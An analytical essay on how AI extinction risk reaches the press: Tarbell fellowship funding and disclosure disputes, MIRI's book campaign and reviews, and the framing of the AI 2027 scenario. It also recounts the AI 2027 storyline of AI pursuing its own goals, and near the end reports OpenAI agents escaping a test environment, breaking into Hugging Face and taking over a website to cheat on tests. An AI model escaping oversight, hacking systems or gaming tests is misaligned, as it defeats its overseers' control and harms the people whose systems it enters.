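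Piper opened with Hawking and Musk, as many reporters did, but then explained that the worry came from research. In her main example, somebody asks a powerful AI to estimate a number with high confidence. The AI works out that it would be more confident if it could use all the world's computers, and that killing everyone with a biological weapon would free them, so it does that and then returns to its estimate. This is Bostrom's paperclip argument with a more mundane goal, which helps because readers are unlikely to see malice in an AI doing a calculation. The headline is also fair, since "the case for" makes it clear that the article presents one side of an argument.

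No event that week had prompted the explainer. An editor who has to justify every story by the day's news would have had trouble fitting it in, and outside money probably made the most difference here.

Outside money also embarrassed Future Perfect. In August 2022 the family foundation of Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire and a large donor to effective altruism, awarded it a grant for a reporting project. His exchange, FTX, collapsed that November. Piper then published messages in which he told her that much of his talk about ethics had been for show. In the article, she disclosed the grant and said the project was on hold. Publishing the messages showed that he did not control the section, although by then he had no more money to give and Vox risked little by offending him.

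Vox has since disclosed ties on both sides of the AI debate. In articles on Anthropic, it has noted that an early investor in the company was behind a foundation that helps to fund Future Perfect. In articles on OpenAI, it has noted that Vox Media, Vox's parent company, signed a partnership with OpenAI.

### Reporters with an outside salary

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays individual reporters and places them at established outlets. It is named after Ida Tarbell, whose reporting exposed Standard Oil's business methods. Its fellowship began as a project of Training for Good, a nonprofit linked to effective altruism. The first call for applicants, *Applications for the 2023 Tarbell Fellowship now open*, listed global poverty and existential risks as suitable topics. Training for Good expected fellows to bring an "impact-focused perspective" to major newsrooms.

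The 2023 Tarbell Fellowship chose seven people from over 950 applicants. Three of them went to TIME, according to the next year's call, *Tarbell Fellowship 2024*. By then, AI had become the fellowship's main subject. The organisers have since raised the pay and changed how they describe the people they want.

| Fellowship | Stipend | Whom the organisers wanted |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Up to $50,000 | Journalists with up to five years' experience |
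| 2024 | $35,000 to $50,000 | People with a deep understanding of AI who could become exceptional journalists |
| 2025 | Up to $50,000 | Would-be journalists concerned about the potential risks of advanced AI |
| 2026 | $60,000 to $80,000; $90,000 to $110,000 for senior fellows | Would-be journalists "thinking deeply" about what transformative AI implies |

The wording in the last row comes from *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open*. Somebody who has thought deeply and isn't worried could qualify under it, but not under the previous year's wording. Fellows now take a ten-week course and attend a week-long meeting near San Francisco before spending nine months in a newsroom. The number of fellows rose from seven in 2024 to 16 in 2025, according to *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, a critical article in the conservative Washington Examiner.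 Hosts have included Bloomberg, The Guardian, NBC News, The Verge, the Los Angeles Times and the South China Morning Post.

Tarbell also pays for individual pieces of work. Roush (2026), in *Tarbell Center offering grants for AI reporting*, lists a round of grants worth $1,000 to $20,000, open to staff reporters and freelancers anywhere. Tarbell's six subject areas include AI companies, jobs, the military and China, but not extinction.

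The largest donor is Open Philanthropy, which manages the giving of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. Open Philanthropy first announced $575,000 for Training for Good, to support the fellowship and the nonprofit's general costs. Longterm Wiki's *Training for Good*, which copies the funder's database, dates the grant to September 2023 and gives a later total of $999,000. Open Philanthropy filed the grant under "growing and empowering the community of people focused on global catastrophic risk reduction", which suggests that better journalism was not the only aim.

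Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists ten other donors, including the Future of Life Institute, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and a grants programme run by Scott Alexander, the blogger who had fallen out with The New York Times.

### What the firewall covers

Tarbell says that neither it nor its donors control what fellows write, and that it judges applicants on their journalism and understanding of AI, "not ideological alignment". Its executive director, Cillian Crosson, says it never directs coverage, assignments or angles. Fellows work under the host newsroom's editors and follow its usual fact-checking process. These terms match the American Press Institute's guidance for grant-funded news, under which the newsroom keeps editorial control, funders don't review articles before publication and nobody accepts "directed conclusions".

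A firewall of this kind protects individual articles, but a grant can still change how many articles an outlet runs on a subject. Jon Greenberg, who discussed grant-funded reporting with about a dozen journalists, warned newsrooms that a funder shouldn't affect editorial independence but "will affect newsroom assignment priorities".

Suppose an outlet has three AI reporters who each write 60 articles a year, six of them about catastrophic risk. That makes 18 out of 180, or 10 per cent. A grant-funded fellow who is more interested in the subject then joins and writes 40 articles in nine months, ten of them about catastrophic risk. The outlet now runs 28 such articles out of 220, or nearly 13 per cent. The number of articles about catastrophic risk has risen by more than half without any donor asking the outlet for them.

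Tarbell's organisers wrote in their 2024 call that their journalists could "focus the collective conversation on the most important risks from AI" and encourage engagement with specific policy proposals. They said that journalism was a neglected career among people who wanted to reduce those risks. The 2026 call still mentions policy proposals. The organisers also asked for people who wanted the truth of a story even when it conflicted with their beliefs. A fellow could satisfy both requests, but the request to focus the conversation on AI risks and encourage engagement with policy proposals reads more like a campaign plan than a newsroom's job advertisement.

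Sawyer Bernath, a Tarbell employee who thinks AI could cause human extinction, wrote in *Some personal thoughts about working at Tarbell*, an Effective Altruism Forum post of October 2025, that Tarbell is not an advocacy organisation and often funds reporting it disagrees with or considers less important. He gave three reasons. Tarbell is probably wrong about some things, and would never find out if it supported only people who agreed with it. Editors want ordinary AI stories far more than stories about extinction. And if Tarbell placed believers at every outlet to write about superintelligence, people would be right to accuse it of manipulating journalism.

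Bernath was recruiting staff, and he stressed that the views were his own. But most of his readers would have liked to hear that Tarbell gets newspapers to cover extinction risk, so he had little reason to play this down. His last two reasons are also practical, which makes them easier to believe than a statement of principle.

### OpenAI's complaint to NBC News

In the autumn of 2025, an NBC News reporter who was a Tarbell fellow wrote that OpenAI had made legal threats against nonprofits that criticised it. One of the nonprofits in the story, the Future of Life Institute, helps to fund Tarbell. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025), a report for the news site Semafor, revealed that OpenAI had complained privately to NBC about who paid the reporter. NBC then quietly added a disclosure to the article.

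OpenAI did not dispute the reporting itself, according to Tani, and declined to comment to him. Crosson found it "telling" that the company was trying to discredit the story without addressing its findings. An executive at an outlet that had worked with Tarbell said OpenAI was "looking for a conspiracy, instead of inward".

They may be right about OpenAI's motives, but NBC should still have printed the disclosure from the start. The Future of Life Institute appeared in the story as an injured party, and some of its money had gone to the organisation that paid the author. Readers would want to know that even if every sentence in the story was true.

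The size of the institute's contribution is hard to judge because Tarbell gives only a wide range, between $100,000 and $1 million, according to the Washington Examiner. At the top 2025 stipend of $50,000, $100,000 would cover two fellows, while $1 million would cover all 16 with $200,000 left over.

Tani also disclosed that Semafor had taken on a Tarbell fellow and ended the arrangement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work, but he didn't explain why. A media ethics specialist he asked for an opinion declined because of ties to one of the organisations involved. Naina Bajekal, the Coefficient Giving spokeswoman who told him that her organisation has no say in coverage, used to be executive editor of TIME. The people who fund, produce and comment on this journalism evidently come from a small circle, though none of this is improper.

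Tani thought fellows had produced real scoops, some favourable to AI and some critical of Anthropic as well as OpenAI. He still advised editors to think twice before accepting reporters paid by an organisation with a point of view when the public trusts the press so little.

### The charge against TIME

*The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo et al., 2026), a TIME cover story published in September 2026, reported on the growing alarm inside the AI industry. Billy Perrigo, Harry Booth and Naomi Nix wrote it, according to La Nación's *La impactante tapa de la revista Time* (2026). On the day it came out, the commentator Jordan Schachtel claimed on X that the Tarbell Center funded two of the three and that TIME had not disclosed this. Townhall (2026), a conservative site, repeated the accusation, naming Booth and Perrigo.

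The charge is unconfirmed. Townhall twice qualifies it with "reportedly" and cites only Schachtel's post. It calls the two reporters "affiliated" with Tarbell, which could mean a current salary, a past fellowship or a few hours of teaching, and it gives no dates or sums. Schachtel also wrote that Moskovitz controls Tarbell, but being its largest donor is not the same as controlling it. Neither TIME nor Tarbell appears to have publicly answered Townhall or Schachtel.

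In a staff memo published two weeks before the cover story, TIME (2026) announced that Booth, who had joined in 2024, was becoming a staff writer, and listed Perrigo among its correspondents. The memo doesn't mention Tarbell. Tani counted four fellows at TIME over several years, so a reporter who joined in 2024 could plausibly have been one of them. Perrigo was writing for TIME before the fellowship existed, so a placement for newcomers would make little sense for him, though he could have had some other tie to Tarbell.

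If Tarbell was paying either reporter while he worked on the cover story, TIME should have included a sentence telling readers, because several of Tarbell's donors campaign on the subject of the article. If TIME was paying his whole salary and a fellowship had ended a year or more earlier, the fellowship would be more like a previous job, which belongs in an author's biography. TIME has disclosed such arrangements before. When the Outrider Foundation supported its coverage of nuclear weapons, TIME announced the fellowship and named the reporter.

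Townhall's argument goes well beyond disclosure and is meant to make readers distrust calls for regulation. But Townhall concedes that none of this "necessarily means the concerns about AI are unfounded".

### Two communities and their money

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, has a broader complaint that disclosing fellowships would not resolve. She argues that effective altruists and rationalists, two overlapping communities, have shaped much of the debate about extinction, and that news coverage hides the extent of their influence. A reporter may quote a research institute, a campaign group and a survey as if they were independent, when the same few donors fund all three. In December 2023 she estimated that effective altruists had put about half a billion dollars into organisations concerned with existential risk from AI.

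If four people reach the same alarming conclusion separately, their agreement is some evidence that it is right, but it is much weaker evidence if all four learned the argument from the same essays and work for organisations with the same funder. An article that gives their job titles may pass the check on expertise and still mislead readers about how independent their views are.

Shared funding also has an innocent explanation. For years hardly anyone would pay for work on AI risk except a few donors who worried about it, so people who already shared that concern went to them. Some of the best-known people warning about AI risk also came from outside effective altruism. Geoffrey Hinton made his career in neural networks and changed his mind about the risk late, and a reporter who presented him as a product of the movement would mislead readers by overstating its influence.

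Newsrooms that accept fellows can defend the practice more simply by saying they need the help. NBC announced large layoffs in October 2025, a month after its fellow arrived. A reporter who has spent ten weeks learning how AI systems work is less likely to illustrate a story about software with a picture of a robot. But a newsroom that can't afford its own specialist will find it hard to refuse the next one it is offered, which raises a concern about dependence.

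AI companies also have financial ties to journalism. TIME's editor-in-chief, Jacobs (2025), told readers that partnerships with companies like OpenAI had helped make the magazine one of the most cited sources on ChatGPT, and that TIME had launched audio briefings with Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. TIME has also acknowledged in print that its owner, Marc Benioff, runs a company that invested in Anthropic. Readers have reason to ask about both partnerships, which benefit the publisher, and Tarbell's stipends, which go to the person who writes the article.

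Other charities fund AI reporting because of different concerns. The Pulitzer Center, for example, funds AI fellows and especially emphasises "marginalized and vulnerable communities", as its executive editor said in an announcement by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. People who think talk of extinction distracts from present harms seldom object to that programme, though its funding arrangement is similar.

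### Looking for an effect on content

Of these critics, only the Washington Examiner has looked at what fellows write. It reviewed articles by the 2025 class and found that AI safety and regulation were among the most frequent topics. It gave no counts and didn't compare the fellows with other AI reporters, who also commonly covered those subjects that year.

Its list of suspect topics is also broad, including deepfakes, cheating, bigotry in AI models, eating disorders and the electricity that data centres use. Most of these are present harms, and the researchers who complain about them most, such as Timnit Gebru, are among the fiercest critics of effective altruism. Only one item, about models that mislead users in pursuit of their own ends, is close to the argument about loss of control. The list fits Bernath's account, in which editors ask mostly for ordinary AI stories, better than the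 idea that the fellowship exists to spread fear of extinction.

The Examiner also cited favourable stories, including one in the South China Morning Post about a company whose research had become more efficient with AI. It objected that the same fellow wrote a few days later about AI models that flatter their users excessively, but covering both is part of a reporter's job.

It also noted that Open Philanthropy gave $1 million to The Argument, a centre-left outlet where Piper now works, for journalism on progress and economic growth. The outlet later published a favourable review of a book about extinction by AI. But the grant was for other subjects, and Piper had been writing about the danger since 2018, so her employer's funding in 2025 can't explain her views.

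Researchers could get better evidence by comparing articles by fellows with articles by their colleagues at the same outlet. People would sort the articles by topic, tone and sources, with the names removed so that they didn't know which writers were fellows. Researchers could also check how often each group quotes organisations that share Tarbell's donors, which would test Weiss-Blatt's complaint directly. A difference between the groups would still be ambiguous, because Tarbell selects people who are already interested in AI. Letters in which a donor asked for a story or blocked one would be much stronger evidence, but nobody has produced any.

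Comparing Tarbell's fellows with applicants who only just missed a place would partly solve the selection problem. Tarbell turns away far more people than it accepts, and some of those who narrowly miss out presumably find newsroom jobs anyway. The two groups would have had much the same interests when they applied, so a lasting difference between their articles would be hard to attribute to anything except the fellowship. Bernath's post mentions more than 2,000 applications to vet, so Tarbell should have the names of the applicants it rejected.

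## The 2025 book campaign and the AI 2027 scenario

In 2025 two groups of researchers tried to reach a mass audience with their own texts, which gave them control that donors who fund reporters don't have. MIRI published a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, through a commercial publisher. The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a story called *AI 2027* on a website. The book presents human extinction as almost certain if superintelligence is built, but doesn't predict when it would happen. *AI 2027* assigns dates to its events and treats those dates as uncertain.

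### MIRI returns to the public

A decade earlier, MIRI had little faith in pamphlets and preferred to reach a few careful readers who might help with the mathematics. By 2022 Yudkowsky had lost faith in the mathematics as well. A review of the book in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, opens with a post from that year in which he called survival "unattainable". ChatGPT then brought AI to wide public attention, and in 2023 MIRI made its case in TIME, a TED talk and podcasts.

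MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced that public communication and policy were now its top priority. MIRI had become more pessimistic that anyone would find a way in time to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, a problem known as alignment. It had become relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to stop work on the most advanced AI for a very long time.

In a communications strategy that May, MIRI said it wanted the major powers to shut down development of the most capable AI systems worldwide. It mainly aimed to persuade policymakers and their staff, but it also needed to persuade their advisers, especially those with national security experience, and the public, because elected politicians want to please voters. MIRI didn't expect to convince most recognised AI experts and didn't think it had to.

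Several people had told Gretta Duleba, the communications manager, that MIRI should be more diplomatic. She gave three reasons for ignoring them: other organisations were already making the moderate case, often while privately agreeing with MIRI; audiences were numb to political language and knew when somebody was manipulating them; and only the full message would move anyone to take measures as drastic as a worldwide shutdown. The last reason is the strongest, since a politician who has heard only that AI might help terrorists has no grounds for stopping the whole field. Duleba offered no evidence for the second, which is a guess about audiences.

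Scott Alexander observed in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* that MIRI and its more cautious allies both say what they believe, and that each side also thinks its own message is better publicity. Since that judgment is convenient for both sides, it would be useful to measure how well each message works.

MIRI divided its output into "wave" content, such as interviews and social media posts, and "rock" content, such as websites and books, which stay useful for years. Someone might hear about the danger on a talk show, look it up, read the book and follow MIRI for more. The plan included a short book for general readers and a detailed online reference for what the book had to leave out. MIRI ruled out organising protests. It also didn't want to make Yudkowsky more famous, because he was already short of time and energy, and it hoped to find another spokesperson.

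Two people did this work at the start of 2024. Howe's *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap* describes three new hires, a late website and a disagreement about readers. The senior staff knew the mistakes clever people in their own circle make about the argument, while the new writers had taught difficult ideas to more ordinary audiences. Each group doubted the other's approach, and Duleba concluded that this was a major obstacle to finishing anything. MIRI began testing messages and holding long conversations with people who knew varying amounts about AI. A supporter had asked it to do roughly this a decade before.

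### How to sell 20,000 copies in advance

In May 2025, Bensinger presented the book in *Yudkowsky and Soares Announce Major New Book* as a warning for the "widest possible audience". Yudkowsky wrote it with Nate Soares, MIRI's president, who was still making its case on television in September 2026.

Soares (2025), in *Eliezer and I wrote a book*, explained to LessWrong readers why advance orders matter. They count towards the first week's sales, which determine the book's place on bestseller lists and so affect how many other people read it. They also influence how many copies the publisher prints. The publishers had told him that 10,000 advance orders would give the book a good chance of making the bestseller list and 20,000 would be a big deal. At that scale, a few thousand committed supporters can change how popular a book appears to be.

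One reader asked why MIRI was holding the text back for four months if the threat was so close. A MIRI employee answered that publishers don't work any faster and that a self-published book would have reached far fewer people. Several readers thought the cover looked cheap. Another reader asked whether informed sceptics had read the draft. Soares replied that the focus groups were made up of people who knew nothing about the subject, because they were the intended audience, and that arguments for sceptics would go online. Another commenter guessed that more than 100 people with many different views had commented on the text. Testing the book on newcomers was sensible, but some of its reviewers would be informed sceptics, and they would review the book rather than the online arguments.

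In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Soares describes the search for endorsements. Famous strangers such as Barack Obama and Oprah Winfrey mostly didn't answer. Most people who work in AI declined to comment, as did most elected officials, though some praised the book in private. Presenters who don't endorse books often invited Yudkowsky and Soares onto their shows instead. MIRI had more success with people it could reach through a friend of a friend, such as the economist Ben Bernanke. Of the seven national security professionals it approached, five gave strong praise, one said he had no time, and Jack Shanahan, a retired general, sent a qualified statement. Yudkowsky and Soares published Shanahan's statement on the book's website, including his remark that he was "skeptical that the current trajectory of AI development will lead to human extinction".

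Soares took the response as solid evidence that people are ready to hear about the danger from anyone who speaks bluntly. The response shows that some prominent people outside AI will publicly endorse a blunt book. But nobody sent them a milder book for comparison, and most of the people asked who work on AI or hold elected office declined.

Soares had already had this argument over SB 1047, a California bill that would have required AI companies to file yearly safety reports. He had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. After the governor vetoed the bill, one drafter decided it had been slightly too controversial. Soares thought politicians had taken it for ordinary business regulation, and that asking for annual reports sounds fishy coming from people who expect everyone to die. He conceded that the veto was consistent with both explanations.

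The campaign was conventional. MIRI ran a competition to design advertisements and arranged an online conversation for people who ordered early, between Soares and Tim Urban, who had explained superintelligence with stick figures in 2015. MIRI's *“If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” release day* (2025), posted on 16 September, thanks an outside publicist and mentions 18 months of work. By then The New York Times had published a profile of Yudkowsky by its technology columnist Kevin Roose, who also interviewed him on a podcast. Semafor had interviewed both authors, Soares had appeared on Steve Bannon's *War Room*, and The Atlantic had printed an excerpt. Roose's profile called Yudkowsky AI's prophet of doom, so the campaign drew more attention to him, although MIRI had not wanted to make him more famous.

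In an appeal to donors that December, MIRI (2025) reported that the book had reached No. 7 on The New York Times nonfiction list and that the authors' interviews and appearances had drawn millions of views. It also said that some members of Congress, whom it didn't name, had told it the book affected their thinking. Soares had written in June that none of the members who praised the book privately would yet endorse it in public.

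The book had cost far more to produce and promote than it earned. Donors gave just over $1.8 million, enough to secure a matching grant of $1.6 million, but MIRI had hoped they would give $4.4 million. It had warned that it didn't know how many of its old funders would pay for public campaigning. One of the jobs it wanted to fill in 2026 was to measure which arguments work. MIRI's fundraising appeal gives no figures that separate the book's effect from everything else that made people notice AI in 2025.

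### The reviews

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence using "anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like the present understanding of AI, everyone on Earth will die. They add that no such machine exists yet and that people can still prevent one. The book's title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, omits both conditions, so Yudkowsky and Soares had simplified their own argument before the press covered it.

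Editors then altered the claim of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in the headlines they gave its reviews. The Times of London headed Tom Whipple's admiring review "AI — it's going to kill us all", which drops the "if". New Scientist ran "No, AI isn't going to kill us all, despite what this new book says" above a review by Jacob Aron, who found the book extremely readable but its argument fatally flawed. The Guardian's headline for its review (Shariatmadari, 2025) used the phrase "how AI could kill us all", which weakens the book's claim that a superintelligence built with techniques like today's *would* kill everyone.

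A reviewer on LessWrong reported the book's claim accurately while disagreeing with it. *Book Review* restates the book's title with the missing conditions in square brackets, then gives the reviewer's own view that "probably" belongs before "dies". The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* also keeps the "if" and attributes the claim to the book's authors. Its reviewer thinks all that matters about such a book is whether it is right.

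Shariatmadari pointed out that many predictions of catastrophe have failed, and that Yudkowsky himself had once claimed nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". But he added that a person can be overconfident and a serial doom-monger and still be right, and that readers have every incentive to disbelieve this message. A bad record is a reason to be less willing to take a forecaster's word, but it doesn't refute an argument that readers can examine for themselves.

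Clara Collier made the most searching objection in Asterisk, a magazine close to effective altruism. In *More Was Possible*, she found the book less coherent than the authors' earlier writing and full of premises they hadn't fully explained. She noted that Yudkowsky was describing hand-coded systems in 2008, yet he has come to the same conclusions about today's neural networks, which learn from enormous amounts of human writing. She thought training on human text might even give a system some human values.

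A MIRI employee replied that the argument had never depended on the design. On this view, any system that can achieve very ambitious things in the real world is hard to aim at human flourishing, and harder still if developers grow it without understanding it. The reply is consistent with what Yudkowsky has said for years. It also means that almost no change in technology could count against the argument, which was much of what bothered Collier.

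The Spectator's *The end is nigh* criticized the remedy Yudkowsky and Soares propose, an international ban backed by military force. The reviewer thought this would "stand a huge chance of starting a global thermonuclear war". Vice had raised a similar objection to Yudkowsky's TIME essay in 2023, and it is still a good one. The reviewer is less fair in suggesting that the superpowers would simply have to trust one another, because MIRI published a draft treaty alongside the book and its governance team studies how countries could monitor AI chips and verify compliance. In the magazine's American edition, Paul Wood called the book important and urged readers to consider its arguments while they still could.

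Reviewers disagreed about both the book's argument and its writing. Transformer's *Book Review* accepted the warning but called the book "such a chore to read", while Aron enjoyed the writing but rejected the argument. In The Atlantic, which had printed the excerpt, Adam Becker called the book tendentious and rambling. He said the authors were earnest, unlike many others who make loud predictions about AI, but he thought they were simply wrong.

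Some reviewers focused on the authors themselves. In The New York Times, Stephen Marche compared the book to a Scientology manual. Grace Byron wrote in The Washington Post that it seemed to be the work of "two aggrieved patriarchs tired of being ignored". Her review, reprinted in the Las Vegas Review-Journal as *Could AI be a truly apocalyptic threat?*, opens by likening the world of AI to "an arcane religion" and mentions people who fall in love with chatbots, a present harm with little bearing on the book's argument. It also calls Yudkowsky a "philosopher and computer scientist", which overstates the self-taught writer's formal credentials. Horvitz had already made a religious comparison in 2009, when he likened enthusiasm for the Singularity to the Rapture.

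The review in Arc made a more useful criticism, that the authors played down their transhumanism to build a coalition against AI. They hope that people will one day re-engineer themselves and that their cleverer descendants might build a safe superintelligence. MIRI had promised the public the plain truth as it saw it, and a reader who joins a campaign against superintelligence might want to know that its leaders hope to see one built eventually. They hadn't hidden this hope, since the first footnote of the 2024 strategy says that never building such systems would be tragic, but few people who bought the book can have read that footnote.

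### A story with dates

Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027* on 3 April 2025. One co-author, Scott Alexander, rewrote much of the material to make it readable. The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company, as its AI systems take over its programming and then its research. Each system helps to build a better one, and China steals one of them. In the autumn of 2027 researchers find signs that the latest system is working towards goals of its own, and a small committee has to decide whether to continue. The story then splits into two endings. In one, the company keeps racing, and within a few years the AI kills everyone with biological weapons. In the other, the company slows down and builds a system that people can control, which leaves a few people with enormous power.

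Charts beside the text change as the reader scrolls, showing such things as computing power and the speed of AI research, and separate papers explain the forecasts behind them. The format addresses a common complaint about warnings of extinction, that nobody will say how it would happen. But each added detail that makes a scenario easier to picture also makes it less likely to come true exactly as written. If a story has ten steps and each is 90 per cent likely given the ones before it, the chance of the whole story is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 per cent.

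The New York Times covered the scenario on the day it appeared, in an article by Roose headlined "This A.I. Forecast Predicts Storms Ahead". Roose also reported doubts about the forecast, including those of Ali Farhadi, head of the Allen Institute for AI, who thought it had no basis in scientific evidence. On the same day, Kokotajlo and Alexander discussed the scenario for hours on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, which is popular with people who work in AI. In May, Kokotajlo was a guest on columnist Ross Douthat's New York Times podcast.

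Vice President JD Vance told Douthat soon afterwards that he had read *AI 2027*. Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might carry on during an American pause and leave "us all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", according to the answer reproduced by MIRI. Some of Soares's friends thought this was a terrible sign, but Soares was encouraged that Vance was engaging with the real problem at all. Few publicity campaigns reach a reader that powerful, but *AI 2027* describes both a race with China and a loss of control, and Vance could take either as its main lesson.

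### When a scenario becomes a prediction

In later articles, reporters usually described *AI 2027* as a forecast of disaster. Axios' *First look*, a story on the group's next project, calls it a report "predicting dire outcomes". Semafor calls it "a gloomy prediction of what will happen if AI progress continues unchecked" and gives the outcome as "Humanity doesn't make it." Semafor's condition that progress continues unchecked roughly describes the choice that separates the scenario's two endings, but neither outlet mentions the ending in which people survive.

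AI 2027 is itself partly responsible for this. Its website opens with "We predict", although the prediction is only that superhuman AI will have an enormous effect over the next decade, and the scenario is presented as its authors' best guess at what that might look like. The title also names the year they considered most likely for the main breakthrough, though most of them expected it to take somewhat longer.

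Those two statements are consistent. Suppose a forecaster gives an 8 per cent chance that the breakthrough comes before 2027, 20 per cent that it comes in 2027, 16 per cent in 2028 and 12 per cent in 2029, with the remaining 44 per cent spread thinly over later years and the possibility that it never comes. The most likely single year is 2027, but the cumulative chance is 28 per cent by the end of 2027, 44 per cent by the end of 2028 and 56 per cent by the end of 2029, so the median falls in 2029. If a headline says the forecaster "predicts 2027", readers may not realise that he gives that year only a 20 per cent chance.

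Kokotajlo's own median had already moved to 2028 when the scenario came out. In November 2025 he wrote on X that progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario and that he now said "around 2030", with a lot of uncertainty. The project then published a new model with later dates. The Guardian reported the change in January 2026, giving the early 2030s for AI that can program on its own and 2034 for superintelligence. Its headline described an expert who "delays timeline" for AI's "possible destruction of humanity", as if he had earlier set a fixed date. Press coverage thus presented the revision partly as a retreat from a firm prediction. The change would have seemed much smaller to readers who had known from the start that his median was later than the 2027 in the title.

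### A first look for Axios

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which recommends a policy instead of describing a disaster. Under the plan, the United States and China would agree to a slowdown that each could verify, and superintelligence would arrive around 2040. Companies in several countries would work towards it slowly and publish almost everything except the model weights, the numbers a system learns in training.

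The authors gave the essay to Axios before anyone else. An exclusive like this gives the outlet a story its competitors don't have, and gives the source a definite date, a reporter with time to read the document and, usually, a respectful hearing. The article quotes Kokotajlo and his co-author Thomas Larsen at length, sets out the plan in their terms and quotes no outside critic. Its doubts about whether politicians will listen come mainly from the authors, who acknowledge the difficulty themselves. None of this makes the article inaccurate, and Axios told readers that it had received the essay first.

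Reed Albergotti didn't have the exclusive, and his Semafor column the next day was more independent. Albergotti, who had interviewed Yudkowsky and Soares about their book, liked the plan's economic optimism but thought the international cooperation read "a bit like a fairy tale". He mentioned critics who want faster progress, and asked whether hope might sell AI safety better than fear. Kokotajlo replied that the goal was careful analysis rather than persuasion, and that the group would probably annoy many people through "clumsy framing". His reply was surprising because he had just arranged a first look with Axios. Neither article mentioned that the group had changed its dates since *AI 2027*.

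### The book and the scenario compared

The two groups are allies, and Yudkowsky and Soares print an endorsement from Kokotajlo that reads "Everyone should read this book." But they differ sharply in how much they rely on a specific scenario. Yudkowsky and Soares include a story about an invented AI called Sable and present it as only one of many ways the disaster could happen. A critic who finds the story far-fetched still has to answer their general argument. The story is central to *AI 2027*, so a missed date looks like a failed forecast even if the underlying danger hasn't changed.

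The dates in *AI 2027* do make its forecasters easier to judge, because anyone can compare the scenario with what AI companies have done by a given month. The book makes no firm claim about when superintelligence will arrive, and if its central prediction of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to confirm it. Sceptics therefore have to dispute the book's arguments rather than wait for events to prove it wrong.

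Both groups published their full case, which no interview would have allowed, but the AI Futures Project kept more control over it. MIRI had to accept a publisher's timetable and can't revise copies already sold, so its answers to critics are mostly online. The AI Futures Project could choose its publication date, and in November 2025 it added a note to its website explaining that 2027 had been the most likely year, not the median. By then the scenario had circulated for seven months under the title *AI 2027*.

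## The extinction headlines of September 2026

On the evening of 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude. In seven posts on X, he accused Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the developers of AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade".

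MIRI's book had taken 18 months of work and an outside publicist. Coxon was unknown outside the industry, but within two days his announcement had over 150 million views, according to Forlini (2026), an AI reporter at Fortune. An Associated Press report in Fortune, *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), put the audience at 100 million people, but view counts don't show how many people saw the post, because one person can see it several times.

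### Why this warning spread

Newspaper readers had already read a good deal that summer about AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026) recounts two incidents. In July, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On the weekend before Coxon's posts, Reuters revealed that a swarm of OpenAI agents had earlier taken over a user-edited German site and used it to cheat in tests.

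Coxon thought his posts spread because of their timing, and pointed to these escapes. Lichtenberg (2026) noted in Fortune that more senior people with better credentials had said much the same at least four times since 2023. Lichtenberg thought the difference was the posts' reach and the political climate. Americans were already turning against AI over jobs, electricity bills and data centres, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

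Coxon also gave The Wall Street Journal an exclusive before he posted anything, as Gizmodo reported in *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*, so a major newspaper had a full report ready. The AI Futures Project had done the same with Axios two months earlier. Amrith Ramkumar, who wrote the Journal's report, said the next day in PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026) that he thought the warning got attention because Coxon was leaving the industry, his claims were so severe and they followed several hacking incidents.

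Most earlier waves of coverage began with a document campaigners wrote to attract attention, such as the open letters of 2015 and 2023. Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google in 2023 is the closest precedent for Coxon's, but reporters then couldn't point to a recent break-in by AI agents. In September 2026 the news came from incidents and from employees who described their colleagues' fears. The advocates' writing still had some influence, as Coxon praised *AI 2027* and *AI 2040* to Wired and said he might produce similar commentary himself.

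### What Coxon and his colleagues wrote

*A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces the thread in full. The thread is mostly about a race between companies. Coxon had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He wrote that many people at OpenAI hadn't grasped how much was at stake. People at Anthropic had, he wrote, but they felt they had to get there first because they believed nobody else would act responsibly.

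He was optimistic about coordination. He thought the attack on Hugging Face had made it easier for American companies to agree on a slower pace, though preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. The thread gives no probability of extinction and barely explains how it would happen, beyond stating that future systems will be able to "hack anything" and acquire power and resources.

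Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, gave the estimate that the Los Angeles Times later put in a headline. He replied that Coxon was correct and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Hubinger said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. In a further reply, which NDTV included in *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'*, he wrote that he thought "the risk from present models is low". Samuel Marks, another team leader at Anthropic, said in a personal capacity that "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)" could come in the next few years.

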